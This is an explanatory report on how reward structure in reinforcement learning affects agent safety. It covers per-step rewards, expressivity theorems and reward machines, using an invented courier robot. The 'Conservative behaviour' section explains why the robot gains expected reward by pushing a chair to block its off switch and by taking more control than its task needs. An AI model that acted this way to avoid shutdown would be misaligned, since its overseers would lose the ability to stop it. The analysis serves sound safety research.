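# How assumptions about reward structure shape the safety of agents

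## What a per-step reward assumes

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward written by a designer. In the standard form, the agent receives a reward after every step, the reward depends only on what happened in that step, and the agent aims for the largest total on average. This form suits board games well, but it is harder to apply to a careful agent, because people may want the agent to do things in a certain order, turn down a gamble that looks good on average, or leave a room as it was. Researchers have proposed other forms of objective for such wishes. Whether an objective makes cautious behaviour easier to specify, learn or guarantee depends a good deal on which part of the standard form it drops.

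### A courier robot and its decision process

In an invented example, a courier robot on a small office floor starts in the mailroom with a parcel for a desk at the far end. Before it hands over the parcel, it must pass a badge check at a reader in an alcove beside the mailroom, one move in and one move back. Two routes lead from the mailroom to the desk. The short one takes four moves and passes close to a vase, which the robot knocks over and breaks one time in ten. The long one takes eight moves and passes nothing fragile. An off switch on the mailroom wall stops the robot wherever it is. Anyone in the office can press the switch, and the robot can use one move to push a chair in front of it.

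The usual mathematical model for a problem like this is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write it as a list of six things, ⟨S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment. For the courier, let it record the robot's square, whether it holds the parcel, whether the vase is standing, whether the chair blocks the switch, and whether someone has pressed the switch.
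- A is the set of actions, such as moving one square or pushing the chair.
- τ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The vase's one-in-ten chance of breaking belongs here.
- μ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
- R is the reward function. Suppose the courier gets −1 for each move and +20 when it hands over the parcel.
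- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does, given the state (or, for an agent with a memory, given everything so far). One complete run produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and the part that has already happened at a given moment is the history. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

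G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 counts as 20 on the first step and as about 8.6 eight steps later. Discounting can also keep the return of an endless run finite. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and infinite when γ is 1. The courier's runs are short, so γ can be 1 in what follows. A run with the badge check then has a return of 20 − 6 = 14 by the short route and 20 − 10 = 10 by the long route.

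Chance enters through τ, and often through the policy too, so a policy usually has many possible returns. Its expected return is their probability-weighted average. An objective that ranks policies by expected return is an additive objective.

### The reward hypothesis and its four assumptions

According to the reward hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", so any goal can be expressed as a per-step reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) trace the hypothesis to the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton, in 2004, and Michael Littman, in 2017. They work out the exact conditions under which it holds, without affirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement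 Learning*, and Skalse and Abate reject it outright in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. These positions are closer than they sound, because the hypothesis, as people use it, combines four assumptions, and one can drop any of them while keeping the rest.

One is that the reward depends only on the latest transition: the last state, the action and the next state. A reward of this kind is a Markov reward, or per-step reward. The sentence from Sutton and Littman doesn't strictly contain this assumption, but ordinary practice adds it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, defend the habit on three grounds. Per-step rewards are the field's standard, they match the everyday idea of what something is worth right now, and rewards over whole histories may be hopeless to learn, since the number of histories explodes with their length. (Five actions already give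 about 95 trillion different sequences of twenty steps.)

The assumption causes a problem for the courier because its state doesn't record whether it has passed the badge check. A robot that has passed the check and one that has skipped it arrive at the desk in the same state, make the same last move and collect the same 20 points. Adding a bonus for the check doesn't help. The detour loses the robot 2 points, so if the bonus is below 2, the robot does best to skip the check. If it is above 2, the robot does best to return to the reader repeatedly and never deliver anything. Discounting changes the break-even point but doesn't solve the problem. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem with a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. Unless slower days also count against the runner, the best plan is to get faster, slow down and get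 faster again.

Then there is the sum. Adding rewards up means that a good step can always make up for a bad one. It need not be so. An agent could care about the best single moment of a run, or the worst. But the sum by itself is a much weaker assumption than it looks, as a construction in Bowling and colleagues makes clear. Suppose a designer can give every history h a score u(h). After each step, pay the agent the change in the score:

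reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If each step's reward is the change in the history's score, the rewards over a run add up to the score of the whole run minus the score of the empty history. Any goal of maximising the average score of the whole run can therefore be expressed as a sum of rewards, provided that the rewards may depend on the history. Summing becomes a serious restriction only when combined with the per-step assumption. However, calculating a history-dependent reward of this kind can require a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited computing power may be unable to do it.

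The hypothesis also allows only one number. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, where someone must decide in advance how much each is worth relative to the others. Some goals can't be expressed as fixed trade-offs. Suppose the office wants its parcels as fast as possible, provided the vase breaks in no more than one run in twenty. The short route breaks the vase one time in ten, so the best policy is to toss a coin and take that route half the time. No penalty for breaking the vase can single out this policy. The short route saves 4 points, so it is the better choice on every run if the penalty is below 40 and the worse choice if it is above 40. At exactly 40, all mixtures of the two routes tie.

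An additive objective ranks policies only by their average return. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, so it must rank higher, though many sensible people would take the 5.

### History-dependence and non-additivity

Summing combines rewards across time, and averaging combines them across possible outcomes. Abel and Ho separate these two operations from the question of what a single reward depends on. The separation is useful because "non-Markovian" and "non-additive" describe independent departures from the standard, though they sound like the same one.

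*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the reward at each step a function of every observation and action up to that step, but keeps the expected value of the plain sum as the objective. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that take events as input and output rewards according to their current state, also let rewards depend on history without changing the objective. A designer can instead leave the courier's per-step rewards unchanged and rank policies by the worst return each could produce, which is one of the simplest risk measures.

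| | Policies ranked by expected sum | Policies ranked in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward depends on the latest transition** | The standard case: −1 per move, +20 for delivery | The same rewards, with policies ranked by their worst possible return |
| **Reward depends on the history** | A reward machine: +20 for delivery only if the badge check came first | The reward machine's payments, with policies ranked by their worst possible return |

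The way an objective is written doesn't always show which column it belongs in. Someone who dislikes gambles might rank policies by the average of the square root of the return, which favours the sure 5 (about 2.24, against 1.66 for the gamble). The square root of the return is a score on whole runs, so the difference construction turns it into a sum of history-dependent rewards, and the objective belongs in the bottom left even though it looks non-additive. Worst-case ranking can't be converted this way, because it prefers a sure 5 to a gamble between 11 and 0 however small the chance of the 0, and no average of finite scores does that.

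### "Markov" is relative to the state

The courier had trouble with the badge because its state didn't record whether the badge had been checked. Adding the entry "badge checked: yes or no" fixes this without changing the office or the goal. Delivery now earns a reward of 20 if the entry reads yes and nothing if it reads no, which is a per-step reward again. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, the Markov property is best seen as a restriction on the state, which has to include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. The same issue arises in Go. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so the stones on the board aren't enough to determine which moves are legal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero therefore took the current position and the previous seven as input.

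The repair works quite generally. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for rewards a finite memory can compute, an agent can do as well as possible on the original, history-dependent goal by looking only at the environment's state and the memory's state. Ordinary learning algorithms then apply, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes as the main attraction of reward machines.

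Adding memory has drawbacks, though. Each extra yes-or-no entry can double the number of states, and if the state recorded the entire history, no state would occur twice in a run, so nothing the agent learned at one moment would carry over directly to a later one. Someone also has to know beforehand which facts to record. Memory alone doesn't help with the cases that truly belong in the right-hand column. For example, a robot that remembers everything and ranks its options by average return still takes the gamble.

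### Conservative behaviour

In this report, an agent behaves conservatively if it obeys prohibitions, avoids gambles, avoids lasting side effects, takes no more control than the task needs, and accepts shutdown.

The courier must never hand over a parcel before the badge check. Telling whether the check has happened requires memory, as explained above. Ensuring that the courier never breaks the rule is a separate requirement, which no finite penalty can meet because a large enough saving elsewhere would outweigh it.

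If the office sets a fine of, say, 30 for breaking the vase, choosing a route involves a gamble. The long route always returns 10. The short route returns 14 with probability 0.9 and −16 with probability 0.1, for an average of 11. The short route is therefore better under the additive objective, but a conservative robot would take the long one.

Now suppose that nobody thought to include a fine. The robot then takes the short route every time and breaks a vase about once every ten runs, without losing any reward. Avoiding side effects means leaving the vase alone even when the reward doesn't mention vases. This is hard to build into an objective because the designer can't list everything in the building that matters. Excess control is a similar worry. The robot might block the corridor so that nobody gets in its way, which speeds up delivery but keeps everyone else out when the errand doesn't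 require it.

Suppose someone presses the shutdown switch before delivery in three runs out of ten. This lowers the robot's delivery reward by 6 points on average, while pushing the chair in front of the switch lowers its reward by 1 point. Blocking the switch therefore increases the robot's expected reward, even if the robot has no hostility towards the office staff.

The last three requirements are hard to place in the table. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. They call such tasks modal, and they think it natural to describe avoiding side effects in the same terms. The off switch is a similar case, except that the ability belongs to other people. If nobody reaches for the switch, a run with the chair in front of it and a run without differ by only one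 point of return, even though nobody could have stopped the robot in the run with the chair.

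## Tasks that no per-step reward can express

No per-step reward can capture the courier's badge check while the state doesn't record whether the check has happened. Measuring how common such goals are requires a definition of a task that doesn't already mention reward. Abel and colleagues propose three such definitions. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice has to express what she wants as a per-step reward for Bob. She can choose any reward values, but she can't change the environment, its states or its discount factor.

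### Three meanings of "task"

Alice might have in mind a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses this kind of task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

She might instead rank some policies as excellent, passable or terrible and leave the rest unranked. The policies' expected returns then have to follow her ranking. Finally, she might rank trajectories of a fixed length, for example by preferring those that reach the goal safely within thirty steps. The trajectories' returns then have to follow that ranking.

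A ranking of behaviours contains information that a description of the best behaviour leaves out. If Alice tells Bob only to reach the exit of a grid as fast as possible, she hasn't told him that walking into a fire is a much worse failure than standing still forever.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three meanings there is an environment and a task that no per-step reward expresses.

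### The two-state example

The proof needs only two states and two actions. In the simplest version, an agent alternates between a left state and a right state whatever it does, and in each state it chooses action A or action B. Its four deterministic policies without memory are AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the action in the left state and the second is the action in the right. Alice wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state, so only AB and BA are acceptable. Logicians call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or".

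Suppose A and B earn rewards a and b in the left state, and c and d in the right state. An agent that starts on the left collects its left-hand reward on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and its right-hand reward on the steps between. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| AA | (a + γc) / (1 − γ²) |
| AB | (a + γd) / (1 − γ²) |
| BA | (b + γc) / (1 − γ²) |
| BB | (b + γd) / (1 − γ²) |

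The returns of AB and BA together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do the returns of AA and BB together. Therefore, whatever numbers Alice picks,

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

where V is the expected return. If AB and BA both have the highest possible return, M, then AA and BB add up to 2M. Neither of them can exceed M, so both equal M. Making the two acceptable policies optimal has made the other two optimal as well.

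No reward can express the looser version of the task either, because if two numbers are both larger than two others, the two pairs can't have the same sum. The same equation rules out a reward for the corresponding ranking of policies and, applied to two-step trajectories, for the ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or the transition function helps.

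No reward works here because the reward for an action in the right state can't depend on what the agent does in the left state. The courier could face the same problem in a corridor if people want it to keep to one side, so that they can predict where it will be, but don't mind which side. Keeping left or keeping right throughout is acceptable, but switching sides isn't. With two stretches of corridor, this is the XOR problem with the acceptable and unacceptable policies swapped, and by the same equation, no reward can express it.

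Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the agent's state is its position and the task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Skalse and Abate give a general condition that explains why no per-step reward makes exactly these four optimal. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some per-step reward exactly when each state has a list of permitted actions and the set consists of all policies that use only permitted actions. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, both actions are permitted in every state, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too. For the same reason, no per-step reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

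Other tasks cannot be expressed because they depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Two couriers might behave identically unless the fire alarm rings, when one would stop and the other would carry on. If the alarm never rings, they produce the same trajectories and earn the same return under any reward, even one that depends on the history. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from their account of goals because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce.

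### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also provide a test that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the occupancy. Once the occupancies are known, each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards.

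For a set of acceptable policies, the test works as follows:

1. Calculate the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy, and of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns.
3. Require each of the unacceptable neighbours to fall short of that return by at least a margin, ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the solution is a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise no such reward exists.

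In the XOR example, steps 2 and 3 require V(AA) + ε and V(BB) + ε to be at most the common return of AB and BA. Adding the two inequalities and applying the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the test shows that no reward expresses the task.

Checking only the neighbours takes much less work. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but a set of two acceptable ones has at most 16 neighbours. The shortcut is valid because one can always turn a poor policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering the return at any step. Any such path from an unacceptable policy into the acceptable set passes through a neighbour, so if every neighbour has a lower return than the acceptable policies, every other unacceptable policy does too.

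Abel and colleagues measured how often tasks are expressible by running the test on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, with 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the number and variety of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no reward that expressed them. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more varied, and it was higher under the looser definition. XOR is therefore not an isolated case, but the results don't measure how often the problem affects tasks people care about, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random.

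A second experiment is more encouraging for cautious behaviour. The agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. Abel and colleagues designated two extremely careful policies as acceptable. Beside the fire, both push in a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. Using the test, they found a per-step reward for this task, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, quickly learned one of the two policies from it. With the usual reward of +1 for the exit and −1 for the fire, the algorithm tended to learn slightly different behaviour. A per-step reward can therefore produce considerable caution if someone has already worked out what the cautious policies are.

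The person designing the reward also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In their example, the agent starts in one of two rooms, chosen at random, and the task is to choose A in the first room and B in the second. In one environment, A means "stay" and B means "switch rooms", so the agent should end up in the first room, and a reward for being there works. In the other environment, the two actions have the opposite effects, so the agent should end up in the second room, and the reward must be for being there instead.

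Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will face. Their proof doesn't fully support this, because it covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. In this example, rewarding the agent directly for choosing A in the first room and B in the second would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that similar cases exist for rewards on actions. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for tasks about what an agent could do.

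### Which preferences a per-step reward can represent

Counterexamples and tests deal with one task at a time. A more general approach is to ask which properties a set of preferences must have before a per-step reward can represent it. Silviu Pitis took this approach in 2019, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh simplified it in 2022, and Bowling and colleagues generalised it further. They begin with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible history. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

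- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third lottery is better than a gamble between B and that same lottery at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

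Preferences that satisfy these four axioms are equivalent to giving each whole history a score, u, and preferring the higher average. The score can depend on the history in any way. To get a per-step reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. They state it as indifference between two gambles, but it is easier to read in terms of scores. For any step t and any two continuations A and B,

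u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. In plain words, putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, by a factor fixed by that step, but may not enlarge or reverse it. What has already happened can make the future matter less, but it can't change what is worth doing next.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the score of a history is a sum of per-step rewards, discounted by factors that may vary from step to step. This class of objectives is somewhat wider than the usual one, which has a constant discount factor γ.

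XOR violates the fifth axiom. After A on the left, Alice prefers B on the right, but after B on the left she prefers A, so the earlier step reverses her preference. The badge check also violates the axiom. Without the check, handing over the parcel is worth the same as standing still for a move. After the check, it is worth 20 points more, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into 20. This preference is not unreasonable, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can repair such failures.

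More memory doesn't fix a failure of the other axioms. Suppose the office limits the risk of broken vases, and choosing between the two routes by coin toss only just meets that limit. The coin toss ranks first, the long route second, and the short route is unacceptable. Continuity requires some gamble between the coin toss and the short route to be as good as the long route. But any chance of taking the short route instead of tossing the coin pushes the risk over the limit, so every such gamble is worse than the long route. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with such a limit can also violate independence.

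Dropping the continuity axiom while keeping the other classic axioms leads to objectives with several rewards in strict order of priority. The office might compare policies by the risk to the vase first, and by speed only when the risks are equal. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences in a Markov decision process require two such rewards rather than one. They find that optimal policies keep many of their convenient properties under a strict priority, but lose them when the objective is to maximize one reward subject to a limit on another. Strict priority is severe, though, since even a one-in-a-million difference in the risk to the vase would outweigh any saving of time.

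### Seventeen ways to write an objective

A designer who finds per-step rewards too limited might switch to the most expressive alternative. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares the expressivity of 17 formalisms, or ways of writing objectives. It counts formalism X as at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

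The result isn't a ladder. Five of the formalisms can each produce a ranking that none of the other four can. Each also goes beyond per-step rewards, as these examples illustrate:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking that no per-step reward produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected sum of rewards that depend on the machine's memory | AB and BA above AA and BB in the XOR example |
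| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole trajectory is true | All policies certain to reach the goal eventually tie for first, however slow they are |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Policies ranked by how well the place where they end up pays, however long they take to get there |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected sum of rewards, minus a charge that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over actions | An even mix of rock, paper and scissors as the only best policy |
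| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of the expected return | All policies above a chosen expected return tie, and so do all policies below it |

Some of the differences between the five are easy to see. A logical statement is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in a strict order, whereas numerical rewards can. Limit average reward ignores anything confined to the beginning of a run. Under a reward machine, a small change in a policy always makes only a small change in its score, but linear temporal logic can treat two nearly identical policies as complete success and complete failure. For example, a policy with a tiny chance of heading for the goal at each step will get there eventually, while one with no chance never will.

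Giving each whole trajectory its own score and ranking policies by their average score can express everything that reward machines, linear temporal logic and limit average reward can, but not everything the other two can. For example, an outer nonlinear objective can require at least a 50% chance of some outcome and add no value for a higher chance. Under an average of trajectory scores, a higher chance is always better if the outcome is worth pursuing at all.

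Subramani and colleagues question whether anyone needs more than trajectory scores. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, any preference between lotteries that such scores can't represent must violate independence or continuity, and many decision theorists think rationality requires both axioms. The office's limit on broken vases is a reason to doubt that rationality always requires them.

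Several formalisms are more expressive still. At the extreme, a designer can express any objective by explicitly ranking all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. They didn't study how much computation this would take, but some of their proofs make the suspicion plausible. One formalism scores a policy by applying a function to several expected returns, and it may need a separate reward function for every possible transition to reach its full expressive power. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, that is 5 million reward functions. Another proof encodes an entire endless trajectory in the digits of a single return, which no computer could store exactly. Abel and Ho make the related point that the history of per-step rewards has had less to do with what they can express than with how convenient they are to compute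 with.

### The best policy or the whole ranking

All these comparisons assume that a reward should rank policies correctly. One could object that this is too demanding, because a designer only needs the best policy to rank first, which is easy to arrange. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. Even in the XOR example, Alice could pick AB, ignore BA and lose nothing she cares about. Skalse and Abate accept the mathematics, and remark that this definition of a task makes the question of what rewards can express rather trivial.

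They reply that training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to favour the better of the imperfect policies that training might produce. Suppose the office pays the courier −1 for each departure from the long route. One half-trained courier dithers three times per run and scores −3. Another makes a single wrong turn, into the vase, and scores −1. The optimal policy is what the office wanted, but the reward favours the courier that hits the vase over the one that dithers. A larger penalty for the wrong turn would fix this case, but in the XOR example no choice of penalties puts both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

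The objection also assumes that the designer already knows the best policy, but people mostly use reinforcement learning because they don't know it. Bowling and colleagues complain that if a goal is just a description of behaviour, an intelligent agent has nothing left to do but carry it out.

These replies are convincing, but they don't show that every error in a ranking matters. Under the strict definition, a reward fails even if it misorders only two policies that no training process would produce. The theorems show that an exact match is impossible, but they don't measure how much worse an agent does with the closest available reward. Skalse and Abate list that as an open problem.

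The objection and the comparison of 17 formalisms are also both limited to policies that choose actions from the current state, without memory. Subramani and colleagues chose this limit because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce policies of that kind. Their impossibility results still hold when policies have memory, but some of their positive results don't. For example, rankings based on occupancy measures are near the top of their hierarchy and reward machines are near the bottom. When policies have memory, a reward machine can give different amounts of reward to two policies with the same occupancy measure, so these rankings can no longer express everything that reward machines can.

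The office wants the courier to check its badge and deliver the parcel, but no deterministic policy without memory does both. A courier following such a policy that turns from the mailroom into the alcove will check its badge, return to the mailroom, and turn into the alcove again, forever. Since no policy of this kind does what the office wants, no reward can make one that does optimal.

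## Reward machines and the memory they add

The courier only needs to remember whether it has checked its badge. A reward machine keeps track of such facts about the past and bases the reward on them.

The term "reward machine" dates from 2018, but the idea is older. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) with the first study of rewards that depend on an agent's whole history, and notes that it already used finite-state machines. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that agents don't perceive reward in the world, so somebody has to program it, and there is little reason to hide the structure of that program from the agent.

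### A machine for the courier

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and events move it from one to another. In its simple version, a reward machine has these parts:

- U is the finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every run starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the run.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the present machine state and the events that have just occurred, and gives the next machine state.
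- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

The machine also needs a labelling function, L, which connects it to the environment. When action a moves the environment from state s to state s′, L(s, a, s′) is the set of events that occurred. In the more general version, each machine state has its own per-step reward function instead of single numbers, so a machine with one state is an ordinary per-step reward function.

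Suppose the office wants the courier to pass the badge check, then deliver, and never enter the server room. Three events matter: check, delivery and server room. With −1 for each move and +20 for a proper delivery, the machine looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Check | Checked | −1 |
| Unchecked | Delivery or server room | Failed (terminal) | −1 |
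| Checked | Delivery | Done (terminal) | +19 |
| Checked | Server room | Failed (terminal) | −1 |
| Either | Anything else | No change | −1 |

Here are two runs by the short route, with a dash for a move on which nothing relevant happens:

| Run | Events | Machine states | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then delivery | check, –, –, –, –, delivery | Unchecked, checked, done | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +19 | 14 |
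| Delivery without the check | –, –, –, delivery | Unchecked, failed | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 |

The last move is the same in both runs, but it earns 19 in one and −1 in the other. A second visit to the reader earns nothing, so the robot has no reason to keep going back the way it did when the office gave a bonus for every check.

If the robot enters the server room, the machine registers a violation and withholds the 20 points, but it doesn't keep the robot out. Like any finite penalty, this loss deters the robot only until it can save more than that elsewhere by going in.

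### The product process

The agent can learn from these rewards if it knows the machine's state as well as the environment's. Combining the two gives the product process, whose states are pairs (s, u). Its transition probabilities are

τ′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = τ(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment moves exactly as before, and the machine's transition function determines its next state. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends only on the latest pair, the action and the next pair, so it is a per-step reward again. Every policy has the same expected return in the product process as with the original environment and machine, so any standard algorithm can be used.

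The courier no longer has trouble in the mailroom, because the mailroom is now two states. In (mailroom, unchecked) it goes into the alcove, and in (mailroom, checked) it heads for the desk.

A reward machine has a fixed, finite memory, which limits the histories it can distinguish. It can represent sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions, but it cannot count without an upper limit. It therefore cannot reward an agent according to how many times the agent has visited a room if that number can grow forever.

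### How learning uses the machine

An ordinary algorithm treats the product process like any other environment and learns each pair of environment state and machine state separately. But much of what the courier learns about moving around the office holds whether or not it has checked its badge. Toro Icarte and his co-authors used this in 2018 in Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps one value function for each machine state and updates all of them after every move.

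Suppose the robot goes from s to s′ by action a. For every non-terminal machine state u, the algorithm works out which state u′ the machine would have entered from there and what it would have paid. It then shifts its estimate of the value of a in s towards

δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) + γ × (the best estimated value in s′ under machine state u′)

If u′ is terminal, only the reward counts. Suppose the courier robot goes to the desk by mistake without checking its badge. Replayed from "checked", the same move earns 19, so the robot learns something about delivering before it has ever passed the check. One accidental entry into the server room likewise counts against entering it from both machine states, though the robot still has to make that one entry.

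Toro Icarte and colleagues' later version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), learns a single value function over pairs of environment state and machine state. It trains on one copy of each experience per machine state. When the values are stored in a table, CRM and QRM are the same algorithm. Both still converge to an optimal policy because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes.

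CRM brought large gains in the original experiments. In a small simulated office, the agent had to fetch coffee and mail or patrol four places without breaking any decorations. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally, well ahead of plain Q-learning on the product process. In a harder test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. With CRM, it averaged nine laps per run of 1,000 steps by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM did no better than random after 30 million steps. CRM adds one update per machine state on every move, but a computer can do some of these updates in parallel.

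A hierarchical method trained a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine. It learned faster at first but often settled on worse behaviour, because each policy triggered its own event as quickly as possible without accounting for what came next. For example, the running robot reached the turning point at full speed and overshot it.

The other method, reward shaping, adds small rewards for progress through the machine. In the coffee task, it also gave the agent 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, because breaking one ends the run and the method has to treat all endings alike. The extra rewards add up to the same discounted total over a whole run whatever the agent does, so they don't change which policy is best, but a half-trained agent still gets an immediate reward for breaking a decoration.

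More recent work confirms that knowing the task's structure helps even agents whose neural networks could in principle learn to remember by themselves. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of four environments. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) report that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, failed on all three of their office tasks. In a second environment, with moving coloured balls, it learned more slowly than their agent with a reward machine on two tasks and failed on the third.

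### Rewards that don't teach an agent to remember

One reason for these failures is that an agent may need memory to earn a reward that does nothing to train that memory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied this with several kinds of neural memory in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In one of their environments, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the run, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get across. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

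A reward machine with a single state reproduces this reward exactly by giving 1 at the goal. It doesn't record the path, although the agent needs such a record to do the task reliably. The five networks with memory succeeded in only 14% to 20% of runs. Giving the agent this machine wouldn't help either, because a reward machine adds only the memory that the reward depends on.

Results depended heavily on which behavior was rewarded. An extra 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised one network from 16% to 75%. Equally frequent rewards for revisiting familiar squares lowered all five networks to 7% or less. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares raised one network from 17% to 63% but barely helped two older designs, which presumably saw more of the path but couldn't remember it.

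Adding a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path reduced every network's success rate to zero, even though a perfect agent never incurs the penalty and the best policy is therefore unchanged. The agents learned to stay on squares they already knew to be safe until time ran out. A bonus for exploring, even one smaller than the penalty, brought the networks with memory back to roughly their earlier success rates or better. A similar penalty caused no such collapse in a second environment, where agents had nowhere to wait without a penalty. Penalising mistakes can therefore teach an agent to avoid them by not doing the task, and this can't be predicted from the reward function alone.

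### Extensions and what they cost

In the courier's machine, a proper delivery always earns the same reward. Real rewards may vary for reasons the agent can't influence, such as the market price of the ore it has mined. A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proves that two machines whose rewards have the same averages lead to the same optimal policy, so this changes little if the designer supplies the machine. It also means that the method, like any additive objective, ignores risk.

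Noise does more damage when the agent has to work out the machine for itself. Ordinary methods look for a machine that matches every observed reward exactly, so they either find none or build a very large one that fits the noise. The stochastic version accepts any reward within a known distance of the predicted average. Someone has to supply that distance, and the noise mustn't hide real differences between rewards. For example, the method can't reliably distinguish a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 from one between 0 and 1, so it could miss a small penalty.

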